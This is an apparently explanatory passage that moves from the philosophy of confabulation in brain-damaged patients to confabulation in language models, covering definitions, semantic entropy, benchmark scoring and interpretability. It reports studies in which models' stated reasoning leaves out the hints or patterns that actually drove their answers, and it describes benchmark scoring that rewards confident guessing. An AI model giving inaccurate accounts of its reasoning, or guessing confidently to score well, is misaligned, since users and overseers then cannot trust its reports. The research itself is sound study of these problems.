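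Wilkinson finds that conflict in some patients with Capgras delusion. DS showed strikingly little concern about where his real father was. Another patient, whom doctors called Fred, once urged his wife, Wilma, to go with him to report Wilma missing. Most of the time, though, he was pleased with the "double", and his wife said that he behaved as he had when they were dating. A man who thought that his beloved wife was missing would surely be looking for her. Wilkinson concludes that some patients do not believe what they say, but that a patient who frantically called the police would believe it.

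Bongiorno (2020), in *Strange Beliefs*, describes almost exactly that patient. YY, a 20-year-old student, locked her father out of the house and phoned the police to say that an impostor was picking the lock. Months later she was still testing him with questions such as where she had held her tenth birthday party, and she said that he and her mother had murdered her real father. By Marcus's standard, YY believed in the impostor and Fred mostly did not, although they had the same diagnosis. If so, there is little point in asking whether delusions in general are beliefs.

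The test applies easily to confabulations that patients act on. The dentist and the retired psychiatrist both acted as if patients were waiting, so they believed it, however bad their grounds were. People who deny that they are paralysed divide in the same way as YY and Fred. Some start a task with both hands, so they believe that they can move the paralysed arm. Others deny the paralysis but use a one-handed method from the start, so they don't believe that they can move it.

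It is harder to tell whether HW believed what he said. He had no opportunity to act on his claim that he had been married for four months, but Marcus's account concerns what a person is ready to do, so he may still have believed it. Wilkinson counts speaking among the relevant actions, though as weaker evidence than crossing a bridge. HW at least reasoned as someone who believed the claim would, because he saw that he needed to explain how he had grown-up children.

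Amnesia makes inaction much harder to interpret. Someone who believes on Monday that his wife is missing should still be looking for her on Tuesday, but a patient with severe amnesia may have forgotten by then that he ever said she was. If he does nothing, he may still have held the belief briefly. Inaction is therefore better evidence against belief in a patient with Capgras delusion and a good memory than in one with Korsakoff's syndrome.

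Another difficulty is that Marcus's account gives us almost no way to tell whether people believe some of their explanations of their own actions. Hirstein mentions patients who say they felt like stretching an arm that moved because a doctor was stimulating their brain directly. It is hard to think of anything such a patient would do differently if she believed this, since the movement is over and nothing she does next depends on why it happened. The same goes for a healthy person who says he chose a photograph because of the woman's dark hair. We could see whether he picks the darker-haired woman from another pair, but that would test his taste in women more than his belief about what caused the earlier choice.

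Currie proposes that delusions are imaginings that the patient mistakes for beliefs. This is an attractive account of confabulated memories too, especially if Michaelian is right that remembering is a kind of imagining. But imagining something can also lead a person to believe it. Wilkinson describes a man who cowers in a corner because he imagines that there is a lion in the room. The man both imagines the lion and believes that it is there.

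### Knowing better and saying it anyway

People sometimes go along with an idea they know is baseless. In experiments that the psychologist Paul Rozin and others published in 1986, participants were unwilling to drink from a bottle labelled as poison, although they knew it held sugared water. The psychologist Jane Risen explains such behaviour by distinguishing quick, intuitive thinking from slower, more careful thinking. People intuitively feel that the drink is dangerous, then recognise the mistake when they think carefully. They may still choose not to correct the intuition, and Risen calls this acquiescence.

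One philosophical argument is that acquiescence can't be belief, because nobody can choose to believe something while recognising that there is no reason to think it true. On this view, the reluctant drinker must have some other attitude to the poison, perhaps one closer to imagination. Superstitions are then a kind of confabulation, since they too are baseless, involve no intent to deceive and make sense of something otherwise unexplained. If so, some confabulators do not believe what they say, and it would be unfair to call them irrational for believing it.

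The premise about choice has critics, including the philosopher Andrew Huddleston. He says he thinks that toasting without eye contact brings seven years of bad sex, even though he knows this is nonsense. He calls this a "naughty belief" because calling it anything else would excuse him from the standards that apply to beliefs. This seems a poor reason, since whether he has a belief should not depend on whether we would like to criticise him for it.

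However, few of the confabulators in the table resemble Huddleston. He says openly that his superstition is baseless, while FD says that she can see her hand pointing. Participants in experiments may resemble him more closely. Fiala and Nichols (2009) observe in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection* that people often begin a confabulated explanation with something like "Gee, I don't really know" and then give a reason anyway. Perhaps these people have noticed that the reason is baseless but do not retract it.

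But "I don't really know" can also introduce a tentative belief, as in "I don't really know where the keys are, but I think they're in the kitchen." Fiala and Nichols admit that their evidence is mostly anecdotal, and add that the usual view, that confabulators do not realise how little they know, has no better support. Hirstein could also deny that these speakers are confabulating, because his definition requires confidence and they openly doubt their own answers.

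Among the patients, HW comes closest to acquiescence, since he agreed that his story was strange. But a strange story can be true, and HW never said that he had no reason to believe his. He found the true account of his marriage even stranger. To acquiesce, he would have to recognise that his claim of four months was mistaken and stick to it anyway, and nothing he said in the interview suggests he did.

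The other part of the argument is that if people form confabulations because they want an explanation, and not because of evidence, this counts against calling them beliefs. Wilkinson's mad scientist example is a good reply. Parents may think their child is unusually gifted largely because they want to, and we would normally say they believe it.

### Ordinary beliefs are untidy too

Bortolotti gives a more general defence of the view that delusions and confabulations are beliefs. Many religious believers hold to their faith whatever the evidence, and people keep prejudices about women or Jews that fit badly with what they know about actual women and Jews. If being slow to change and poorly integrated meant that something was not a belief, these would not be beliefs either. Most people would reject that conclusion and say instead that delusions and confabulations are irrational beliefs.

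The reply works well against anyone who requires beliefs to respond to evidence, but less well against Marcus. Wilkinson points out that she was willing to say that many people do not believe what they claim to. We already say this of some ordinary people, such as the boss who praises equality but hires unfairly. A bigot who ignores the evidence but acts on his prejudice at every opportunity is still a believer on anyone's account, including hers.

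So the comparison with everyday life supports attributing belief to the dentist, who ignores the evidence and acts on the confabulation. It gives less support in the case of patients who deny their paralysis but never try to use the arm. It also helps the case for belief in the woman who said that her husband had been cremated and was on her ward, because healthy people hold contradictory opinions too, usually by not thinking of them at the same time. She stated both in one conversation, so her case is more extreme, but it may differ only in degree.

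### Half-belief, and belief that comes with speaking

Belief may be a matter of degree. Someone who is 60% sure that it will rain takes an umbrella if it is no trouble, but leaves it at home if he has a heavy bag. On this view, HW's laughter would mean that he was only fairly sure of his story, so he might have bet a small sum on the four months but not a large one.

Degrees of confidence can't account for FD, who was as sure as anyone could be. But what she said didn't fit with everything else she had reason to know. Other philosophers have proposed in-between states for people who have some marks of belief and lack others. According to Wilkinson, Maura Tumulty thinks that delusions and many everyday attitudes are in-between states, and Andy Egan calls delusions "bimaginations", partway between believing and imagining.

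Such labels accurately describe the mixed columns of the table and avoid forcing a yes or no on FD, but they explain little by themselves. Saying that HW half believes in his marriage is useful only if one adds details, for instance that he will defend it in conversation but would not plan an anniversary, and the label adds nothing to those details.

Bongiorno defends the view that delusions are beliefs, using what psychologists call the Spinozan theory. On this theory, people accept an idea automatically and unconsciously as soon as they entertain it, and rejecting it takes a further step. If so, we should expect irrational beliefs whenever that further step fails.

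Bongiorno writes about delusions, but the Spinozan theory fits confabulation at least as well. On this account, the thought of a recent wedding comes into HW's mind, he accepts it as anyone would, and the damage to his frontal lobes prevents him from rejecting it. This is close to Hirstein's two-stage theory. If the Spinozan theory is true, HW already believes he has been married for four months when he says so. But the theory is a disputed claim about how everyone's mind works, and this conclusion is no more secure than the theory.

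Speaking may also create a belief. Bortolotti cites research by Stephen Ceci in which young children came to believe stories that adults had encouraged them to make up. Something similar seems to have happened to the adults who had to invent events in a film and to the students whose political opinions moved towards an answer they had never given. If people's authority over their own attitudes rests on self-regulation, as de Bruin and Strijbos argue, a person who says what he thinks also commits himself to continuing to think it.

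So a person can make a statement without believing it and later come to believe it. A child who invents a trip in a hot-air balloon because an adult keeps asking does not believe the story at the time, but may believe it months later. A patient with severe amnesia who repeats his answer a week later is more likely to have made the same mistake again.

### Three theories of assertion

Whether HW asserted that he had been married for about four months is a separate and easier question. Philosophers have three main theories of assertion.

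According to the oldest theory of assertion, to assert something is to express a belief in it. If "express" is taken strictly, nobody can express a belief he does not have, just as nobody can vent anger he does not feel. HW's answer is then an assertion only if he believed it. But on this reading a liar asserts nothing, which is hard to accept, since his victims complain that he told them something false. Most defenders of the theory therefore mean only that the speaker presents himself as believing what he says, whether or not he does. HW did that when he answered a plain question with a plain statement, and again when he told the interviewer that he really believed it.

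A second theory, best known in Robert Brandom's version, treats assertion as a kind of commitment. Someone who asserts that the shop is open permits others to rely on the claim and repeat it, and takes responsibility for defending it if they challenge him. HW evidently accepted that responsibility. He could have dismissed the question about his children, but he offered the adoptions as a defence.

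HW may have been unable to meet this commitment, because the memories that would have settled the matter were out of his reach, but people often take on commitments they can't fulfil. A man who signs for a loan he can never repay still owes the money. The problem is more serious for patients who forget a conversation within minutes. Such a patient can defend his answer while he remembers giving it, but nobody can sensibly ask him to withdraw it the next day. Courts sometimes cancel a contract because one party did not understand what he was signing, and we may want to treat the commitments of the most severely amnesic speakers in a similar way.

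Listeners treat confabulating patients differently. Hirstein writes that the brain damage can turn a "rock-solid" source of information into someone little more reliable than a pathological liar, and that people who knew the patient before may come to see him as a different person. A nurse who hears for the tenth time that a patient was at the office yesterday doesn't call the office to check. But her ignoring the claim doesn't show that he hasn't made one, since the boy who cried wolf was still making a claim after the villagers stopped listening to him.

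The third theory defines assertion by a rule. Timothy Williamson argued in the 1990s that the rule is to assert only what one knows. This would explain why "How do you know?" is a fair reply to an assertion, and why "It's raining, but I don't know whether it is" sounds odd. HW's claim that he had been married for four months was false, so he did not know it and broke the rule. He still made an assertion, just as a footballer who handles the ball is still playing football.

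Knowledge is a better standard than truth for judging confabulation. A patient who says it is Tuesday and is right only by luck still fails that standard, because the patient does not know what day it is.

HW may not be to blame for breaking the rule. If his injury prevented him from telling accurate memories from false ones, he has an excellent excuse. But he needs an excuse only because he made an assertion he was in no position to make.

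### Assertion without belief

On all of these theories except the strict reading of the first, people can assert what they do not believe. Lies are the familiar example, but confabulators are not lying, so a sincere example is more useful. Jennifer Lackey imagines a schoolteacher who rejects evolution because of her religion but recognises that the scientific evidence supports it. She thinks her pupils should learn what the evidence supports, so she tells them that modern humans evolved from an earlier species. She doesn't believe this, but she isn't trying to deceive them. Few people would deny that she has asserted it, and she has to answer if a pupil asks how she knows.

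A patient who denies her paralysis but always avoids using the arm may be in a similar position, although unlike the teacher she doesn't realise it. On Marcus's account, she does not believe that the arm works. But when she tells her doctor that it does, he can write down her answer, question it and contradict it. Her answer is as much an assertion as the same answer from a patient who reaches for a tray with both hands.

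The reverse also happens. When the dentist walked out of the building without a word, he showed what he believed and asserted nothing.

### Pointing, drawing and giving reasons

Hirstein counts pointing and drawing as claims. Pointing can be an assertion. If a traveller asks which road leads to the station, someone who points left has told the traveller something and is answerable if it is wrong. A patient who points to a piece of fabric to show what he felt with the other hand is also asserting something. *Self-Deception and Confabulation* notes that the right half of a split-brain patient's brain can understand simple language and answer by pointing with the left hand. This is a reason not to limit assertion to speech, because otherwise one hemisphere might answer questions without ever asserting anything.

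It is less clear that a drawing counts as an assertion. Hirstein mentions patients who produced meaningless drawings as if they were correctly reproducing designs they had seen. If a doctor says "Draw exactly what you saw" and the patient hands over the drawing as finished, he has in effect claimed that the design looked like that. But he may also have just been following the instruction badly. An extra line might be a false memory, a slip of the pencil or an attempt to make the figure look nicer. The doctor could find out whether the line is part of a claim by asking the patient whether the original had it.

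If confabulated reasons come from the drive for understanding that Coltheart describes in *Confabulation and conversation* (2017), the speaker would be giving a mistaken account of a cause. A rival view treats these reasons as premises in an argument, which people offer mainly to show that a choice or opinion was a good one. This view draws on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that human reasoning evolved more for persuading others and evaluating what they say than for finding the truth on one's own.

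Jonathan Haidt's experiments on moral judgement fit this rival view well. He told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception and come to no harm. Most people immediately said that it was wrong. When asked why, they mentioned inbreeding, remembered the contraception and gave another reason, such as emotional harm, which the story also ruled out. Many ended by saying that they just knew it was wrong. Changing their answer makes sense if they were offering premises to support their judgement, since a false premise no longer supports it. It would be odd if they were reporting what caused the judgement, because a bad reason can still have been the cause.

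HW's claim about adoptions also fits the view, since he used it to defend his answer of "four months" against an objection. The view fits less well with that original answer, or with FD's answer that her finger was two inches from the doctor's nose, since neither HW nor FD was arguing for anything when they gave those answers. It is a theory of the reasons people give when asked to explain themselves, not of confabulation in general.

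Someone who offers a premise normally asserts it, because a premise supports a conclusion only if the speaker puts it forward as true. But the speaker need not believe it very firmly, since a person who is certain of a conclusion may offer whatever premises would support it and be willing to give up any one of them. HW, for example, changed the details of the adoptions without wavering about the marriage.

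This affects how a doctor should test for belief. In a case published in 1994, a woman with Capgras delusion said that the impostor's eyes were a different colour from her son's, that he was less brawny, and that her real son would not kiss her. If her doctor compared the man's eyes with an old photograph of her son and she admitted that the colour matched, he would learn that she held that premise loosely. To learn whether she believes the man is an impostor, he would do better to watch whether she sets a place for the man at dinner and whether she ever looks for her son.

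## How confabulation is defined and measured in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program running it picks one, usually with some randomness. The probabilities come from training on an enormous amount of text. If someone asks for the birthday of a little-known chemist, a date is a very likely continuation whether or not the training text contained the right one. The answer can be fluent, specific and wrong, much like the retired office worker's account of yesterday.

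### Hallucination or confabulation

When a language model makes up an answer, most researchers call it a hallucination. According to Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, the word came from work on computer vision, where image generators produced distorted or invented objects. It fits text less well than pictures, because a hallucination in a person is a false perception, and a model that invents a birthday has not misperceived anything. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) make this objection in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* and cite earlier writers who recommended "confabulation" instead.

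Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations*, report two further reasons for the change. "Confabulation" is thought to be less hurtful to people with mental illness, and it does not suggest malice, whereas "fabrication" might. The word also applies to healthy people, who often get the details of a story wrong without meaning to.

The main objection, which Sui and colleagues concede, is that "confabulation" also describes a model as if it were a person. Šekrst says that hallucinations in AI do not, so far, correspond to any underlying mental state, and if she is right, the same is true of confabulations. Clinicians add that the patient does not intend to deceive, which is informative about a person, who could have intended to, but not about something incapable of intention, such as a broken thermometer.

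Berberette and colleagues define a model's confabulation as a confident but misleading output "generated with the intention of accurately fulfilling the user's prompt". They avoid attributing perception to the model, but they attribute an intention to it, even though they also say that language models have no awareness.

Not everyone who wants to replace the term "hallucination" prefers "confabulation". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication".

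Sui and colleagues define confabulation as an impulse to turn the available information into a coherent story, and they think it may be useful. To support this, they used a program to score each reply in three collections of dialogue from 0 to 1 for how much it resembled a story. Replies labelled as hallucinations scored higher than the others in all three. The difference was large in two collections, but people wrote the replies in one of these (0.62 against 0.52), and the other mixed human replies with those of older models. In the third, the only collection where a chatbot had written all the hallucinated replies, they scored 0.655 and the others 0.638. This is weak evidence about language models, though it fits what Bortolotti and others say about the benefits of confabulation in people.

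Other researchers use the word for any text with a certain kind of error. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) define "scientific confabulation" as fluent, plausible but false scientific text. They took answers from a science forum on Reddit and had a model reverse a claim or swap a term, for instance "your DNA" for "your RNA". People then checked that each altered answer was plausible and false, which left 1,001 examples. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, judged single answers correctly 67% of the time. When asked which of two answers contained the error, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

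These results measure how well models detect errors, not how often they make them. The errors were also planted on purpose. When one word in a forum answer is swapped this way, nobody has sincerely asserted the altered answer. Calling it a confabulation therefore uses the term more broadly than even the broad definition, which requires a claim made without intent to deceive.

### The American government's definition

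The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the term "confabulation" in July 2024, in the Generative AI Profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The profile defines confabulation as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. It also includes output that departs from the user's instructions or contradicts something the system produced earlier in the same context.

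This definition requires the content to be false, so it excludes a lucky guess. It doesn't mention belief or memory, and it refers to the effect on the listener instead of the speaker's lack of intent to deceive. A false answer that the system marked as doubtful would not count, because it is not confidently stated. The longer passage is harder to reconcile with the short definition, because it would also cover a summary that ignores the user's request for three sentences, and such a summary may contain nothing false.

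NIST notes that some commenters objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because these terms attribute human characteristics to machines. It does not consider whether "confabulation", a word for a symptom in patients, does the same.

The profile has always been voluntary guidance. NIST wrote it under an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In June 2026, NIST still offered the profile on its *AI Risk Management Framework* website as a companion to the framework, but also announced there that it was revising the framework, which dates from 2023. The revision might change the profile's definition of confabulation.

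### Answers that vary and answers that persist

Researchers who build tests need a narrower definition than NIST's. Two of the most careful definitions are close to opposites, though they come from papers that share an author, Yarin Gal of Oxford.

Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen and colleagues published the earlier definition in *Nature* in 2024, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They used "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick tokens. Their example is a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug that acts on a mutated protein called KRAS G12C. When asked the identical question several times, a model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes named a different mutation, G12D. Their definition excludes errors that a model makes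 consistently, such as repeating a falsehood it learned from its training text.

To detect arbitrary answers, they had the model answer the same question several times and grouped the answers by meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in one group because each implies the other. They then measured how spread out the answers were across the groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th meaning, and Σ sums over all the meanings. In the simplest version, pᵢ is the share of answers with that meaning. If ten answers split 5, 3 and 2 among three meanings, then H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, whether they are right or wrong.

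Semantic entropy detected wrong answers moderately well. Across the models and question sets that Farquhar and colleagues tested, it was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Calculating it doesn't require an answer key, so it can flag doubtful answers even when the user doesn't know the correct one.

In a definition published in October 2026, Kim and colleagues call a confident wrong answer a confabulation only if rewording the question, changing the instructions and changing how the program picks tokens all fail to produce the right one. If any of these changes works, they call the error a "semantic illusion", after an effect in psychology in which people fail to apply what they know. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark.

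The table shows how each definition classifies four sets of ten answers, assuming the first answer in each set was wrong and the model never expressed doubt.

| Ten answers to one question | Semantic entropy | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five are right, and five are split 3 and 2 between two wrong answers | 1.03 | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| All are wrong, split 5, 3 and 2, and no rewording helps | 1.03 | Confabulation | Confabulation |
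| All give the same wrong answer, but a rewording produces the right one | 0 | Not a confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| All give the same wrong answer, and no rewording helps | 0 | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

The definitions agree about the second row, because Kim and colleagues require only that the answers stay wrong, so the answers can vary. They disagree about the sotorasib question, which belongs in the first row, and about the learned falsehood in the last row. A developer who read that a new method halved "confabulation" would need to know which definition the report used.

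Neither definition matches the clinical one well, because neurologists use "confabulation" both for false answers that stay the same and for those that change. In the same interview, HW kept to his claim that he had been married for four months under repeated questioning, as in the last row, but gave three different ages.

Hirstein's patient, who names the wrong day four times before correctly answering "Tuesday", is a particular problem for Kim and colleagues. Under their test, the fifth answer would show that he could access the knowledge, so his four errors would count as semantic illusions. But he got the day right only by luck. Farquhar and colleagues would count his wrong answers as confabulations because they vary so much, which seems the better classification.

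Kim and colleagues justify the word "confabulation" by saying that clinicians use it for errors patients make to fill gaps left by missing or inaccessible knowledge. This is the gap-filling hypothesis, and tests of patient groups mostly count against it. The patients in Granada could often find the right answer after training, so at least some of their errors were more like semantic illusions.

### The re-elicitation test

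Kim and colleagues first surveyed how other researchers use "hallucination". They collected 91 papers on text that had the word in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as output unfaithful to a source document, and 4% as output that contradicts itself.

They also asked whether each paper had tried rewording its questions before concluding that a model needed outside information. According to their tables, 48 of the 91 papers concluded that it did, at least in part, and 41 of those 48 had not tried rewording. Those 41 did not necessarily omit a relevant test, because "not tested" includes papers to which the question does not apply.

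Their full table lists only 11 papers that use a model's uncertainty as a stand-in for hallucination. They write that 77% of papers either use uncertainty to detect hallucinations or don't distinguish between the two, but that total includes every paper that defined hallucination as unfaithfulness or self-contradiction, and they had already excluded those papers from the comparison.

They then surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. All but one said hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, and four said their own work did so. Nineteen chose "knowledge availability" (whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has) as an important way to classify errors. At most half chose sensitivity to wording, which Kim and colleagues use to measure availability. The survey was small and voluntary, and participants may have cared more than most about definitions.

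The test itself starts with a question that has a known answer. If the model gets it wrong, the researchers ask again in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions (such as "Return a concise answer only") and five settings for how randomly the program picks tokens. They then label the question:

- **Semantic illusion**, if any of these attempts gives the right answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty**, if none does but the model at least once says that it doesn't know or is unsure.
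- **Confabulation**, if every attempt gives a confident wrong answer.

More attempts can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse, so the share of confabulations is an upper limit on how much knowledge is really out of reach. In practice about ten paraphrases are enough, since labels based on ten agreed well with labels based on all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The labels also stayed mostly the same when the random settings changed. With one model, the answers were worded identically only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time.

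A paraphrase might reveal the answer, so Kim and colleagues checked whether the rewordings made the right answer more probable to begin with. On average, they barely raised its probability for either kind of error.

Lucky guesses are harder to rule out. On questions labelled as semantic illusions, the right answer typically appeared in only 13% to 17% of paraphrases. Trivia questions usually have too many possible answers for guessing to explain all of these successes, but it could explain some, especially over hundreds of attempts. Requiring the right answer two or three times would make the label more convincing.

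The label for uncertainty has the same weakness, and it matters more here. If a model names a false author in every attempt but one, and says "I don't know" in that one, it counts as having expressed uncertainty about the question. Kim and colleagues would not call the false answers hallucinations, although a user would very probably have seen one of them.

### Fourteen methods compared

Kim and colleagues then sorted the errors of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and tested 14 published methods on them. Some methods detect a probable error, and others also try to correct it. "Verbal" methods check whether the answer sounds unsure, "semantic" methods check whether repeated answers agree, and "latent" methods use activity inside the model. Others add facts from outside the model. None of the methods had access to the paraphrases or the labels.

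Seven of the methods estimate uncertainty. The table gives their average results with instructions that only asked for an answer and with instructions that also told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the invitation** | | | |
| Average hallucination score (0 to 1) | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
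| Errors missed | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Detected errors corrected | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| **With the invitation** | | | |
| Average hallucination score (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Errors missed | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Detected errors corrected | 2% | 30% | 0.4% |

The difference in corrections is the firmest result because it is large compared with the variation between methods and appeared in both models. A critic might say that it is true by definition, since semantic illusions are errors that a small change can fix. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods had no access to the rewordings, and that the difference also appears for methods that don't use rewording. This answers that specific objection, but a question that a model sometimes gets right is easier for that model, and one would expect almost any intervention to do better on it.

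Methods that add outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of confabulations. This is more surprising, because if a model confabulates because it lacks a fact, supplying the fact should correct the error. The most likely explanation, which Kim and colleagues also suggest, is that these methods often fail to supply the missing fact.

The results on detection are weaker. Without the invitation, the seven methods missed confabulations and semantic illusions about equally often. With it, they missed half the confabulations on average, but confabulations then made up only 4% of the errors, and the methods varied too much for the average to mean much.

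Kim and colleagues count it as a failure that these methods gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty, which their definition of hallucination excludes. But many of the methods' designers wanted to flag any answer likely to be wrong, including one like "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912." The comparison is also flawed because the methods were given only the reply to the original wording, while the label covers all the attempts. Some of the replies labelled as uncertain may therefore have expressed no uncertainty.

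Latent methods detected confabulations better than verbal or semantic methods did. This makes sense, because nothing in the text of a confident error shows that it is wrong. But the comparison included only four latent, three semantic and two verbal methods, and some belonged to more than one group.

All these results come from short factual questions and two models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026. Larger models know more, so the proportions would change. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting the kinds of error separately, and trying to reword a question before building a system to look up the answer. This advice doesn't depend on the proportions.

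### Scoring that rewards guessing

Inviting the models to say "I don't know" reduced confabulations from 36% of errors to 4% with ten paraphrases, and raised expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%. The share of semantic illusions hardly changed. These figures exaggerate how often the models declined to answer, because a single "I don't know" is enough to change the label. They do show that the models could produce the words on most of the questions they had otherwise always answered confidently and wrongly. The patients in Granada, who received similar advice as part of their training, got more answers right instead of leaving more unanswered.

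In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues offer an explanation of why models seldom say "I don't know" unprompted. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Developers want high scores, so they train and select models that guess, as students do in an exam with no penalty for mistakes.

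Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both answer the same 60 correctly. On the other 40, the first always declines to answer, while the second guesses and is right one time in ten. The first scores 60, and the second scores 64 and ranks higher, despite giving 36 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors and telling the model the rule in advance. If the model is told to answer only when it is more than t confident, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then gains p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at one half, each error deducts one point, so the guessing model's score falls to 64 − 36 = 28, while the cautious model's stays at 60.

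When OpenAI, where most of the authors worked, announced the paper, it compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. The usual scoring ranks the older model higher, although it was wrong almost three times as often.

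In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that penalises wrong answers but not declining to answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy at the time, answering just over half of the questions correctly. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining. Newer models have since replaced it, so the figure does not describe the models of late 2026, but it shows that a model can answer more questions correctly than its rivals and still rarely decline the ones it cannot answer correctly.

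Scoring cannot fully explain these errors. Kalai and colleagues also argue that a model trained to imitate text will make some errors before anyone tests it, because certain facts follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect such a model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Better scoring would give developers a reason to train models to say when they don't know a date, though it would not supply the date.

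### What models say about how they reached an answer

In experiments on healthy people, researchers could tell that an explanation was false because they had arranged the real cause of the choice. With a language model, researchers can also examine the internal processes that produce an answer. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a simplified copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose parts were easier to interpret and traced which parts affected which.

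"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

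Carrying the 1, as the model's explanation described, is a sound way to do the sum, but it isn't what the model did. The model's training text must contain many descriptions of carrying the 1, and probably none of the two paths it actually used. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people draw on their culture in much the same way to explain their choices.

The evidence is limited because the simplified copy only approximates the model, and the team said that their methods gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model was asked how it had done the sum, so it is a stretch to read its reply as instructions for doing the sum, in the way that the shopper might only be saying what would make stockings worth choosing.

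The same study found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of parts that favoured "I can't answer" was active by default, and other parts switched it off when the question mentioned a familiar name. If the name was familiar but the model had little other information about the person, the refusal could still be switched off, and the model then gave a false answer. This loosely resembles Hirstein's two-stage theory, in that there is a gap in knowledge and a failed check on it, but here the check fails because the name's familiarity is misleading, not because of damage.

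Other researchers have introduced the cause themselves, as Nisbett and Wilson did. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern, just as no shopper mentioned the position of the stockings. In a 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These studies show that the pattern or hint affected the answer and that the model's account usually left it out, though they don't measure the computation directly.

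More recent work tests whether a model can explain why its own decisions succeed. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had models choose settings for a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. Little of what a compiler does is visible from outside. The models' choices often made the code run better, but their explanations of why did not match the measurements. Their success rate was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanation. In a second task, the models chose settings for training a machine-learning system, where more was visible. They often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it, and their success rate was 30 points lower than their rate of correct explanation. The combined difference of 61 points has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 33 to 91, and comes from only two tasks.

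The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks, so a reader could not have used coherence to tell the right ones from the wrong ones. But Chacón Sartori compared them with what happened to the code, not with the model's internal processing. A model that was wrong about the compiler might still have chosen the settings for exactly the reason it gave, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku was wrong about its own calculation when it described carrying the 1.

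## Whether a language model's false answer expresses a belief or is an assertion

A student asks a chatbot for a journal article showing that thiamine restores the memory of people who have stopped drinking. The chatbot, which can't search the internet, cites an article that doesn't exist. It gives two authors, a title, a real neurology journal, a year, a volume and page numbers, and doesn't warn that it might be wrong.

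Hirstein wrote his six conditions for people. Applied to this chatbot, they come out as follows:

| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It claims that the article exists | Met | A claim in Hirstein's sense need not be an assertion |
| It believes this | Disputed | It depends on what a belief is and on what happens inside the model |
| The thought is ill-grounded | Met | The process that produced the reference often produces articles that don't exist |
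| It does not know that the thought is ill-grounded | Met | This may be trivial, since something that knows nothing doesn't know this either |
| It should know | Disputed | It depends on what the chatbot is for and what information it could have used |
| It is confident | Disputed | The wording shows no doubt, but other measures of confidence may be low |

The easiest point to establish is that the reference is ill-grounded. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) uses nearly the same example. Records, other witnesses and later events can expose a person's mistaken report, but no such check is involved when a language model produces a citation from textual patterns alone. The citation may still be right, but only by chance, as Hirstein's patient was about Tuesday. If the chatbot had copied the same line from a library catalogue, the line would have been well grounded. Whether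 a citation is well grounded therefore depends on the model and any tools it is using, and can't be judged from the wording.

### What a belief in a language model would be

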